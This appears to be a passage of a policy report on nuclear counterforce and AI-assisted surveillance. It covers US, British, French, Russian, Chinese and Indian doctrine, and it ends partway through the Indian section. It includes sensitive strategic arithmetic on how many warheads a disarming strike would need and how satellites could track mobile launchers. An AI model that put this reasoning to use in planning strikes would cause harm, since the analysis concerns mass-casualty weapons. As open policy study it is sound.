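The second Trump administration chose not to write a new posture review. In March 2026 the Pentagon told Congress that it was conducting a narrower "nuclear strategy review" (Liang, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, 2026). Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defense for policy, said in August that the Pentagon would not release the review publicly (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say*, 2026).

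Colby told the same conference that the review would examine "rationally employable, limited options" that would favour the United States and might keep a war from escalating. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, took this to mean more types of tactical nuclear weapon, which have a shorter range and a lower yield. Colby argued that a president might refuse to order a huge strike over a regional war, so threatening such a strike would not be credible. He also came close to accepting that the United States cannot disarm China, saying that neither country could "absolutely dominate" because both have nuclear weapons.

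That day NBC News reported, citing five people familiar with the plans, that the new strategy would emphasise tactical weapons and play down damage limitation, though not necessarily drop it. Ankit Panda told Breaking Defense that the administration was postponing the problem of limiting damage from Russia and China at the same time, but would probably keep some ability to limit damage from each. Some Republicans in Congress want a larger long-range force. Congress has already paid to reopen missile tubes on American submarines and ordered plans for putting more warheads on land-based missiles.

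Wilkins (2026), in *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons*, reported that on 24 November two Democratic senators were still urging the Pentagon to drop its plans for more tactical weapons. The 2024 report therefore remains the latest detailed public statement of American targeting policy. Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, both said declaratory policy would not change.

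A shift to tactical weapons would not end the demand for better ISR, because ships, troops and regional missile launchers also move. A president who wanted to use only one or two low-yield weapons could not make up for an old sighting by covering a large area with warheads.

### What counterforce demands of surveillance

Better surveillance can reduce the number of warheads needed for an attack. By Li's figures, attacking 20 mobile launchers would take 1,520 warheads, most of what the United States has deployed, if the sightings were 30 minutes old, but only 80 if they were 7 minutes old. Attacking a hundred new silos would take another 200 warheads at two per silo, and better surveillance could reduce that number only by showing which silos were empty.

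China is adding both kinds of target. The Pentagon estimates that China's operational warheads rose from the low two hundreds in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024, and expects more than 1,000 by 2030. American planners used to treat China as "a lesser included case", meaning that a force large enough for Russia would also be large enough for China. The 2024 guidance requires them to be able to deter Russia, China and North Korea simultaneously, including during a war. Franklin Miller, who helped design American nuclear strategy, argues that the United States must be able to threaten the key assets of Russia and China "separately and in combination".

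The Pentagon also said in 2024 that it might have to change the size of its force. Its previous report, from 2020, had not mentioned a possible increase, according to Arms Control Today. In a March 2026 statement reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), Assistant Secretary Robert Kadlec called deterring both countries at once the "central, organizing challenge" for American defence strategy.

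Satellites in low orbit circle the whole Earth and can watch both countries, so a second adversary does not double the number needed. But a drone or attack submarine can be in only one place at a time, and software would have to learn two sets of launchers, decoys and hiding places.

The timing would be harder still, because an attack on one country's nuclear forces would alert the other, which could then disperse its own launchers. A planner who wanted to disarm both would have to find all of their nuclear forces at the same time, and might have to attack a country that would otherwise have stayed out of the war.

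### The argument over counterforce

Supporters of counterforce think it helps the United States protect its allies. An American president might hesitate to risk losing New York to defend Warsaw or Seoul, but would have less reason to hesitate if a strike could greatly reduce the enemy's retaliation. Some also make a moral case. A study group convened in 2023 by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argued for saving some lives "even amidst catastrophe". It accepted that retaliation would probably still kill more people than American leaders would consider acceptable.

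In *The Nuclear Force of Necessity*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters and Glickman (2026) argue that even before anyone uses a nuclear weapon, an enemy who fears fast regional strikes must disperse or shelter some of its forces, leaving fewer for a conventional campaign. They want nuclear versions of two existing American missiles, a hypersonic weapon fast enough to hit moving targets and a cruise missile that they admit is too slow to do so.

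Some of their evidence, however, weakens the case for counterforce. To show that American launchers near the front could survive, they point out that Ukraine blunted Russia's first missile attack in February 2022 by quickly moving its air-defence batteries, even though Russia had good intelligence on the batteries' locations. Chinese and Russian launcher crews could do the same.

Acton argues that the United States could not limit the damage from a nuclear war enough for a president to find one much more acceptable. Launchers can take shelter, Russia can launch on warning, and the Pentagon thinks China will soon be able to do the same. Either country can also build more missiles. The United States could deploy roughly 1,000 more warheads fairly quickly, but Acton does not expect further large increases before the early 2040s at the earliest, because American industry is already struggling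 to replace old weapons.

Counterforce also makes arms control harder. To target the Russian and Chinese arsenals together, the United States would need more warheads than either country has, and neither is likely to sign a treaty that allows it fewer than the United States. In the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), Daryl Kimball and Xiaodon Liang would welcome an end to the damage-limitation requirement, partly because the requirement gives rivals a reason to fire early, but they oppose building more tactical weapons.

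Acton argues that the United States should stop targeting nuclear forces, their command systems and national leaders, and target only conventional forces and the industry that supports them. Attacking those targets would still be enough to destroy an enemy as a functioning state. Acton also wants planners to consider keeping surveillance aircraft away from areas where missile launchers patrol, and not trailing missile submarines in their bastions. These limits would make a conventional war harder to fight, and Acton says only people with access to secret information can judge whether they are worth it.

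Russia and China would doubt such a promise at first. Acton expects them to believe it once they see that the United States is not adding warheads. But better ISR could make their mobile launchers much more vulnerable to the United States even if it added no warheads. Russia and China would therefore also look at American satellites, which the United States would keep for conventional war whatever it promised.

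Acton has the stronger case on Russia and China, which have large forces and many ways to protect them. The case against counterforce is harder to make for North Korea, which has a small arsenal and a small territory. Acton, like MacDonald, objects that studies such as Lieber and Press's assume that crews would make poor use of shelters. This objection is a good reason to doubt that a disarming strike would succeed, but it does not show that a strike would save no American or South Korean cities.

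### How American forces survive

Detection threatens the United States less than any other nuclear power, because some of its quiet missile submarines are always at sea. These submarines are a large part of why it can wait during an attack. The Department of Defense keeps the ability to launch under attack but says that American retaliation does not depend on it, and under the 2024 guidance planners are to keep reducing the pressure to launch that way. If an enemy learned to find the submarines, that pressure would increase sharply, because the silo-based missiles would have to provide more of the retaliation.

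American bombers are easier to watch. Between 9 and 15 March 2026, several waves of unidentified drones flew over Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, which houses three squadrons of nuclear-capable B-52s. According to Liang, a confidential briefing described long-range control links that resisted jamming. Drones over a runway can reveal how many bombers are there and when they leave, and counting parked aircraft doesn't require advanced AI. Correll told Congress that Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers in 2025 had exposed similar dangers, and that a Pentagon council had endorsed new requirements for dealing with them.

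### Britain's ambiguity and its one submarine

Britain says it would use nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of its NATO allies. The government said in its 2021 Integrated Review that it would remain "deliberately ambiguous about precisely when, how and at what scale" it might do so. Britain has not ruled out using nuclear weapons first. It promises not to use them against non-nuclear states that keep to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but reserves the right to reconsider if chemical or biological weapons, or new technologies with a comparable impact, make this necessary.

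Britain does not publish a list of targets. It has about 40 warheads at sea, too few to do much against Russia's nuclear forces. Using two per silo, it could attack only about 20 silos. Better ways of finding launchers would therefore add little to British deterrence.

Britain's nuclear deterrent depends on keeping its submarines hidden, so better ways of finding them could destroy it. Britain has four missile submarines and has kept at least one on patrol since 1969, while the others train, undergo repairs or wait in port. The commander carries a sealed letter with the prime minister's instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The submarine can therefore retaliate even if it loses contact with London, and it does not have to give away its position by transmitting. In 2025 the government announced that it would buy F-35A aircraft able to carry nuclear bombs, but the bombs would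 be American and Britain could not use them without American consent.

A second submarine at sea would be the most direct protection, but Britain would struggle to keep two of its four boats on patrol all the time, and a new type of sensor might find both.

In 2021 Britain raised the limit on its stockpile to 260 warheads, abandoning a plan to cut it to 180, and cited "technological and doctrinal threats". That phrase could include submarine detection, but the government did not name it.

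### France's vital interests and final warning

President Emmanuel Macron set out French nuclear doctrine at the Île Longue submarine base on 2 March 2026 (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron*, 2026). France threatens any state that attacks its "vital interests", which it deliberately does not define. These interests include mainland France and its overseas territories but extend beyond French borders. *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen* (Fayet, 2026) traces the idea that events abroad could affect these interests to a 1972 government White Paper.

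Before a full strike, the French president may order one nuclear warning, which France would not repeat. The warning would signal that the conflict had changed in nature and give the enemy a last chance to stop. Macron did not say what it would hit. If the warning failed, France would inflict what its officials call unacceptable damage, from which no state could recover. Macron said a single French submarine carries nearly a thousand times the power of the first atomic bombs.

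French doctrine differs greatly from Colby's limited options. France rejects a graduated nuclear exchange. It has no tactical nuclear weapons, and Macron said it would not return to them. In a 2020 speech, he described France's targets as an enemy's political, economic and military nerve centres. Most of these stay in one place, so France does not have to find hidden launchers to carry out its threat, but it does need to know how the enemy's air and missile defences work.

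France relies mainly on submarines to ensure that some of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *La dissuasion nucléaire française* says that at least one of the country's four missile submarines is always on patrol, with missiles that can reach about 10,000 kilometres, and that others could sail at short notice. France also has nuclear-armed Rafale fighters, which operate mainly from three air bases. Unlike Britain, it could still have some nuclear weapons if an enemy found and destroyed its submarine on patrol, provided the aircraft had left their bases in time.

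### Why France is building more warheads

In the same speech, Macron ordered the first increase in French warheads since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* (2026). He gave four reasons: improving enemy defences, the rise of regional powers, the possibility that adversaries might act together, and nuclear proliferation. The ministry's brochure similarly cites more complex threats and expected advances in defences. Neither the speech nor the brochure mentions a fear that an enemy could find French submarines. Macron said that the submarine *Le Téméraire* would soon put to sea and "disappear".

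Adding warheads is a sensible response to better defences, because if an enemy could stop half of France's warheads, France would need twice as many to do the same damage. It would be a poor response to better detection, since an enemy that sank a submarine would destroy every warhead on board. A government worried about detection would more likely want quieter submarines or more of them at sea. France is replacing its four ballistic-missile submarines, and the first of the new class, *L'Invincible*, should enter service in 2036.

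France's silence is only weak evidence that it is not worried, because no government that depends on hidden submarines would gain by announcing that an enemy might find them.

Macron's speech comes closest to expressing a worry about being found when it discusses aircraft. Under what he calls "forward deterrence", allies can join French nuclear exercises, support them with conventional forces and temporarily host French nuclear-capable aircraft. OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026) lists seven possible hosts: Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Sweden. Macron compared the aircraft to submarines in the ocean and said spreading them across Europe like an "archipelago" would complicate an enemy's calculations.

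An enemy already knows where France's three main nuclear air bases are. If the aircraft could also be at any of a dozen airfields in other countries, the enemy would have to find out which ones were in use or attack them all, which would bring more countries into the war. But aircraft on a runway are easy to photograph, so dispersal works only if the aircraft move more often than the enemy can check.

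The French president alone would decide whether to use France's nuclear weapons and what counts as a vital interest. Macron offered no formal guarantee, because a rigid one would reduce an enemy's uncertainty. France and Britain have said since 1995 that any threat to the vital interests of one would affect the other's, and in July 2025 they made it possible to coordinate their nuclear forces. If an attacker believed that both would retaliate, it would have to find at least two submarines instead of one, but neither country has promised to retaliate for the other.

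France may also want more AI-assisted ISR, even though its nuclear doctrine requires little of it. Macron wants Europe to build satellites and radars that detect and track incoming missiles, and conventional weapons that can strike deep inside enemy territory. Those weapons would need good intelligence on their targets.

### What they promise about AI

All three governments say that people will control their nuclear weapons. The US Department of Defense promises to keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using them. The Arms Control Association reports that Britain, in its 2022 defence AI strategy, said it would maintain human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". France joined the other two in a paper on the subject that year. The French defence ministry also stresses that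 only the president can order a nuclear strike. Perry World House notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disown the idea of a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

None of these promises limits the use of AI to find another state's nuclear weapons. Britain's wording allows AI in its nuclear systems, provided people keep political control. The American promise covers more, because "informing" a president's decision could include the intelligence behind it. But it requires only that a person take part. If software searched thousands of satellite images for Chinese launchers and an analyst approved each result after looking at it for a minute, the United States could say it had kept its promise.

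## Russia and China

Russia and China keep many of their nuclear missiles on mobile launchers, and both fear that the United States could destroy those launchers in a first strike. Russia says it may use nuclear weapons first, while China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it never will.

### Russia's conditions for nuclear use

President Putin approved Russia's current nuclear policy by decree on 19 November 2024. The English text, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), lists five conditions under which Russia could use nuclear weapons:

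1. Russia receives reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched at it or its allies.
2. An adversary uses nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia or its allies, or against Russian forces or facilities abroad.
3. An adversary acts against critical state or military infrastructure, and its loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation.
4. A conventional attack on Russia or Belarus creates a critical threat to their sovereignty or territorial integrity.
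5. Russia receives reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons, and these cross its border.

Russia has loosened its condition for using nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack. The 2020 version of its doctrine required a threat to "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*.

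These conditions allow Russia to use nuclear weapons but do not oblige it to. Ukraine has sent hundreds of drones across the border in a single night, and it damaged Russian strategic bombers in 2025, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. One of the decree's principles is to keep an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of nuclear use. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) adds that it is unclear whether Russia's "territories" include the parts of Ukraine it has annexed, or whether the Russian military has changed its actual plans.

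The condition on infrastructure is the most relevant to surveillance. "Actions" is broader than "attack", so it could cover a cyberattack that cut Moscow's links to its launchers, or a laser that blinded an early-warning satellite. It would be hard to apply the word to a satellite that only tracked a launcher, because tracking does not disable anything.

The decree also lists the military dangers that nuclear deterrence is meant to counter. These include missile defences, precision conventional weapons, hypersonic weapons, armed drones, anti-satellite weapons and strike weapons in space. The list does not include reconnaissance satellites or AI, which could help find Russia's launchers.

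In October 2022 the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov told a United Nations committee that commercial satellites used to help Ukraine could become legitimate targets. Two months later Putin said that the United States had long worked on the idea of a disarming strike against command posts, and that Russia might consider adopting the same idea.

Russia's condition for using nuclear weapons against a mass air attack seems to address the fear that American sensors could find its launchers, allowing cruise missiles and aircraft to attack them with conventional warheads. Russia could respond with nuclear weapons once the attackers crossed its border, without waiting to learn what they carried. It would have more time than in a ballistic missile attack, since a cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour would take over an hour to reach a launcher 1,000 kilometres inland.

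### Launch on warning and Perimeter

The first condition on the list allows Russia to launch on warning, after satellites have detected the heat of an enemy's missiles and radars have confirmed their course. Kristensen and colleagues report that only Putin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff are thought to have the briefcases used to authorise a launch, and that one of the other two must cosign Putin's order. Missiles fired from the North Atlantic could reach Moscow in about ten minutes, so just finding the second person could take too long.

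Perimeter is a backup in case Russia's leaders die or lose contact with their forces before they can order a nuclear launch. The Soviet Union brought it into service in 1985. According to former Soviet officers, the leadership switches it on in a crisis. If sensors then detect nuclear explosions on the country's territory and the links to the General Staff fail, a small crew in a deep bunker gains the authority to fire command missiles. These missiles carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and, in flight, broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces.

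Accounts differ over how much of Perimeter is automatic. In popular descriptions, often under the name "Dead Hand", a computer launches the missiles by itself. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on the system, said that the crew in the bunker made the final decision and that the Soviet Union had rejected a fully automatic version. Outsiders cannot check whether Russia has changed the system since. Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty.

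Russia has kept command missiles of this kind. Kristensen and colleagues report that a regiment at Yurya operates the Sirena-M, which recently replaced an older model. The Sirena-M is a version of a modern Russian missile that probably transmits backup launch codes and carries no nuclear warhead. This is good evidence that Russia still invests in getting orders to its forces after an attack, but it does not show who or what would decide to send them.

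Yarynich thought Perimeter made nuclear war less likely, because leaders who trusted it could wait for proof of an attack instead of launching on warning. That argument depends on enough launchers surviving to receive the order. If Russia's leaders came to believe that American sensors had located most of their launchers, Perimeter would give them much less reason to wait.

### What better detection would change for Russia

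*Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 198 mobile launchers with intercontinental missiles. These missiles can carry 558 warheads, about half the total for Russia's land-based missiles. Another 126 missiles are in silos, and Russia has 13 missile submarines.

Li's study of Chinese launchers gives a rough idea of what an attack on this force would require. If the United States knew where every mobile launcher was when it attacked, and used eight warheads on each, it would need 1,584 warheads. Using two on each silo would add 252. The total of 1,836 is slightly more than all the warheads the United States has deployed, and the attack would leave Russia's submarines untouched. If the sightings were 30 minutes old, no arsenal would be large enough.

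Destroying Russia's mobile launchers in their garrisons would take far fewer weapons than destroying them after they disperse. Some garrisons are easy to watch because Russia has replaced its old mobile missiles faster than it has built shelters for the new ones. Kristensen and colleagues have seen support vehicles parked under camouflage nets and whole units waiting on temporary concrete. Change detection could show when such a unit leaves. The launchers' vulnerability in garrison gives Russia a strong reason to send them out early in a crisis.

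Russia has also tried to make the launchers harder to follow. It has given at least five divisions of mobile missiles a laser called Peresvet for "covering up their maneuvering operations". Kristensen and colleagues think this may mean blinding spy satellites. As with jamming, Russia would have to use the lasers where there are no launchers too. Karakaev said in 2022 that Russia was developing a more mobile launcher, and in 2023 he stressed its stealth. He did not mention it in his annual interviews in 2024 or 2025.

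Russia relies on keeping its missile submarines in bastions in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, from which their missiles can reach the United States. This reduces the area an enemy has to search, but Russian ships, aircraft and attack submarines can attack the searchers.

Better detection would therefore be unlikely to disarm Russia. It would more likely lead Russia to rely more on its silo-based missiles and on launching them quickly.

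### China's pledge and its new silos

China's State Council Information Office restated the country's nuclear policy in a November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. China promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", and never to use them or threaten to use them against states that have none. It also wants the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. It proposed a treaty on this in 1994 and raised the idea again in 2024.

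The white paper says China keeps its nuclear forces at "the minimum level required for national security", without giving a number. The Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* explains that the Chinese military's similar phrase "lean and effective" always meant whatever number would ensure retaliation as China's enemies got better at counterforce. China could therefore build many more warheads without changing its stated policy.

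China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, when it held about 290 warheads, according to Hui Zhang's *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026). The Pentagon used to project about 1,500 warheads by 2035 but has left that figure out of its reports since 2023. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), consider such growth possible, though China would need to produce more plutonium or enriched uranium to go far beyond 1,000. They also point out that American intelligence has been badly wrong before, projecting in 1984 that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994.

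China's most visible change is about 350 new silos. Three desert fields at Yumen, Hami and Yulin hold 320 of them, spaced roughly three kilometres apart so that one warhead cannot destroy two. The other 30 are in mountains further east and are for an older type of missile. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of the desert silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no sign of widespread loading, although they caution that it could have happened unseen.

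An attacker who does not know which silos hold missiles has to strike them all. At two warheads per silo, striking all 320 desert silos would take 640 warheads. If the attacker could tell that only 100 were loaded, it would need 200. Better surveillance could save the United States more warheads by identifying the loaded silos than by finding many of China's mobile launchers, and software is well suited to watching a fixed site for deliveries.

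China also has roughly 137 mobile launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States, based on subtracting the desert silos and 18 older silos from Kristensen and colleagues' total of 475. It keeps many launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles.

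### Whether launching on warning fits no first use

The Pentagon thinks China is moving towards launch on warning, which Chinese writers call "early warning counterstrike". China had probably put five early-warning satellites into orbit by early 2025. According to Pentagon findings summarised by the Heritage Foundation, they can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of its launch, and an alert can then reach a command centre within three or four minutes. In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as it would have to if it launched on warning.

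Whether launching on warning is compatible with no first use depends on when an attack begins. The white paper commits China to "striking only after being attacked", which allows it to fire while enemy missiles are still in the air if an attack begins at launch, but not if it begins when the first warhead explodes. The first reading is reasonable, since a government that fires at a state whose missiles are already on the way is hardly starting a nuclear war.

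Launch on warning is compatible with the intention behind China's no-first-use pledge, but it makes the pledge depend on the quality of China's sensors. If China launched in response to a false alarm, it would have used nuclear weapons first, even if its leaders believed they were retaliating. China could also correctly detect incoming missiles but wrongly conclude that they carried nuclear warheads, because a satellite that detects hot exhaust cannot distinguish a nuclear warhead from a conventional one.

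The evidence that China has adopted a launch-on-warning policy is incomplete. In a 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes. Its commander ordered the troops to launch on the spot instead of evacuating. Kristensen and colleagues think this suggests the battalion was practicing launch on warning, but reports of the exercise did not say whether the missiles were nuclear. They also think the new silos and satellites could simply help China disperse its forces and fire quickly in a crisis, without necessarily firing on warning.

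The way China controls its warheads suggests that it is not yet ready to launch on warning day to day. It stores nearly all of them away from its missiles, and Kristensen (2026) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that only about 34 are on missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's study, both the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership, and the Central Military Commission must agree before nuclear forces go on alert. If an American submarine's missile took 14 minutes to arrive, as in Li's study, China would have roughly ten minutes after the alert reached a command centre, which is too little time for both bodies to meet and agree and for warheads to be fitted.

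Corruption may slow the change further. American intelligence found in 2024 that some silo lids did not work properly, and Xi Jinping has removed many senior officers of the missile force. Kristensen and colleagues think these purges make him less likely to hand over warheads in peacetime.

Better American surveillance could give China a reason to keep more warheads on its missiles all the time. In a crisis, China would have to move warheads by road or rail from storage sites to its missile brigades, and this could be the easiest part of its preparations to see. The United States already knows where to point its satellites, and software could flag the first convoy. Chinese leaders might fear an attack at that moment.

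China's pledge may also have an exception, although the white paper's wording does not allow for one. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons.

### The Pacific missile test of July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. China had tested a long-range missile there in 2024, for the first time since 1980. The navy called the new test routine annual training and said it had notified relevant countries in advance (Global Times, *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine*, 2026). Australia, Japan and New Zealand criticised the launch (NPR, *China test-launches a ballistic missile in the South Pacific*, 2026).

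Analysts disagree about which missile China tested from a submarine. Kristensen and colleagues believe it was the older JL-2, which flew more than 7,200 kilometres and so reached its maximum range in a test for the first time. A Chinese expert quoted in Guo and Liang's *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026) believed it was the model China showed at its September 2025 parade, with a range of probably over 8,000 kilometres. The United States called it an intercontinental missile, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China submarine missile test reveals progress and persistent nuclear challenges*, but that term covers any range above 5,500 kilometres and so fits either missile.

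A missile's range affects how easily the submarine carrying it can be detected. From waters near China, the JL-2 can reach Alaska, Hawaii and Guam but not the contiguous United States. To threaten cities there, a submarine carrying it has to pass through straits where the United States and its allies can listen for it. With a longer-range missile, the submarine could stay closer to China. The Pentagon thinks China has already replaced all its deployed JL-2s with the longer-range JL-3. If so, a JL-2 test would provide little information about the missiles Chinese submarines now carry on patrol.

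### Why China is building more warheads

Hui Zhang argues from Chinese-language sources that China has always sized its nuclear force against its main adversary. By the 1980s it could strike back at Soviet cities, and its leaders thought that was enough. After 2011 they came to see the United States as the main threat, and they set the size of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016. Zhang thinks they worried most about whether the force could survive an American counterforce strike and get through American missile defences.

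Chinese official statements fit this account fairly well. In the white paper, China says it is improving its early warning, missile penetration, rapid response and survivability. It accuses "a certain country", plainly the United States, of seeking absolute superiority, and objects to Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system. It also warns that military uses of AI, space and cyberspace are changing the balance between offence and defence. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese military writings call for forces stealthy enough to avoid detection.

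More warheads would help China against both surveillance and missile defence, so the size of its arsenal cannot show which concerns China more. Suppose 10 per cent of its warheads survived a first strike and American defences stopped half of those. About 15 warheads would get through from an arsenal of 290, and about 50 from an arsenal of 1,000. The results would be the same if only 5 per cent survived and there were no defences.

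The silos are deeper inside China than nearly all its other intercontinental missile bases, and beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. This suggests that Chinese planners took conventional precision strikes seriously. In 2021, China tested a glide vehicle that travelled about 40,000 kilometres around the world, on a path that could avoid defences built to face missiles coming over the North Pole. The test suggests that they were also concerned about missile defence.

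Other explanations emphasize ambition more. Kristensen and colleagues list national prestige and the wish to be a world-class military power among several likely motives. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) asks whether China still wants only a stable nuclear relationship with the United States. Some American officials think China wants parity, but even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American stockpile.

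Many also suspect that China wants to use its nuclear weapons to coerce others. The best evidence for this is the DF-26, a regional missile that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. China had 18 launchers for it in 2018 and has about 300 now. The Pentagon thinks China is probably developing warheads of under ten kilotons, which the DF-26 would be well suited to carry. China would not need such weapons just to threaten retaliation against American cities. But most DF-26s probably have conventional missions, and China could want small warheads to answer a small American nuclear strike.

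China's defensive and coercive motives for strengthening its nuclear force are hard to separate over Taiwan. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* describes a Chinese goal of "strategic counterbalance", meaning a nuclear force strong enough to deter or restrain American intervention. Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* treats much the same aim as defensive, because China wants to avoid being coerced by the United States. Both interpretations can be right, because a force that the United States cannot threaten to destroy would make China safer and would also make a conventional attack on Taiwan less risky for China.

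Fear for the survival of its forces, including fear of missile defence, explains most of China's nuclear build-up, but fear of AI-enabled detection in particular explains much less. If Hui Zhang's dates are right, Chinese leaders chose the scale of the build-up before the Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017. A government worried mainly about detection would also be unlikely to put 320 silos in open desert, unless it had concluded that hiding alone was no longer enough.

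### Their own surveillance

China has built a very large surveillance system. According to SatNews' *DoD Report* (2025), the Pentagon counts at least 1,189 Chinese satellites, more than 510 of them for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The Pentagon describes the Chinese military's core operational concept as "multi-domain precision warfare", which involves connecting sensors and commanders in one network and using AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in American forces. China also uses satellites to track American and allied forces and guide precision strikes, according to a Pentagon account summarised by SpaceNews.

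Most of this seems intended for a conventional war in the western Pacific, where China would want to find aircraft carriers and strike air bases. The same satellites could watch American nuclear forces, but they would add little to what China already knows about the silos. Images of bomber bases would be more useful, but submarines on patrol would remain hidden.

China also has too few warheads for a disarming strike. Aiming two warheads at each of the roughly 400 American silos that hold missiles would take 800, more than China's whole stockpile. Ellis (2025), in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, also judges China's older silo missiles too imprecise for counterforce. The Heritage Foundation quotes Frank Kendall, then US Air Force secretary, as saying in 2021 that China might be moving towards a "de facto first-strike capability". With 1,000 warheads, China could try to destroy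 the American silos, but it would have only about 200 left, and American submarines could still retaliate.

Russia already has enough warheads to attack the American silos and does not need AI to do so. A version of its main land-based missile reportedly carries more powerful warheads for hardened targets. But American submarines are as hard for Russia to find as they are for China. Russia also has far fewer satellites than China, and it failed to hit many of Ukraine's air-defence batteries after they moved in 2022, which suggests that it was poor at following mobile targets even in a neighbouring country.

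## India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel

Russia and China could lose most of their launchers and still retaliate. India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel have between 60 and 190 warheads each and far less territory than Russia to hide them in. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher has a 36 per cent chance of destroying every launcher in a force of 20, but almost no chance of doing so in a force of 100.

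Short distances also help the attacker. Missiles take only about ten minutes to fly between India and Pakistan, according to *India and Counterforce* (Rajagopalan 2020). In that time, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could reach any point in an area of about 140 square kilometres. By Li's figures, covering that area would take about nine 100-kiloton warheads, compared with 76 for a 30-minute flight.

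A small territory still offers some protection, because no attacker could bomb all of it. Covering Israel's roughly 22,000 square kilometres would take some 1,300 of those warheads. The attacker therefore still has to find the launchers, although the same satellites and drones can check a small country much more often than a large one.

### India's pledge and the doubts about it

India has published only a summary of its nuclear doctrine. The summary (Prime Minister's Office, 2003) says India would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or on Indian forces anywhere, and that the retaliation would be "massive and designed to inflict unacceptable damage". India also kept the option of answering a major chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons, so its pledge is weaker than China's. The cabinet committee that approved the summary also reviewed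 India's targeting strategy but did not publish it.

Several senior Indians have since questioned the no-first-use pledge. Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, wrote in 2016 of a "potential gray area" in which India might strike first if it were certain that an enemy was about to launch. That November the defence minister, Manohar Parrikar, asked why India should bind itself, though he said this was his personal view. A later defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said in August 2019 that India had kept strictly to the pledge but that what happened in future would depend on circumstances.

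### The case that India is drawn to counterforce

In *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019), the American political scientists Clary and Narang argued that such remarks were part of a larger change, and that India was developing options to destroy Pakistan's longer-range nuclear weapons, possibly before Pakistan had used any.

Since the 1980s, India has failed to stop attacks by militants whom it accuses Pakistan of supporting. A conventional reprisal large enough to stop them might provoke Pakistan to use nuclear weapons. After militants attacked its parliament in 2001, India took weeks to mobilise its army and then did not attack. The army responded by planning faster, limited offensives, known as Cold Start. When gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008, the government still judged attacking Pakistan too risky. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile meant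 for use against invading troops.

If Pakistan fired a Nasr at Indian tanks on Pakistani soil, Indian doctrine would call for massive retaliation. Many analysts doubt that an Indian prime minister would kill millions of civilians in response. A small nuclear reply would be more believable, but Pakistan could then destroy Indian cities with its remaining long-range missiles. Clary and Narang think this makes a massive strike on those missiles, which may number only several dozen, an attractive third option. The doctrine allows this because it does not require retaliation to be against cities.

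But if Pakistan expected such a strike, it would have a reason to fire all its nuclear weapons at once. India would then have a reason to attack before Pakistan used its first battlefield weapon. Clary and Narang believe this explains why some Indian officials want India's no-first-use pledge to allow pre-emption.

They also point to what India has bought and built. It has more accurate missiles, some of them stored in sealed canisters that probably already contain the warhead, and it is working on missile defences. Its surveillance improved greatly in 15 years:

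| | 2003 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Best Indian optical satellite, smallest visible detail | 5.8 m | 0.65 m |
| Best Indian radar satellite, smallest visible detail | None in orbit | 1 m |
| Longest range of a surveillance drone | 300 km | 1,000 km |

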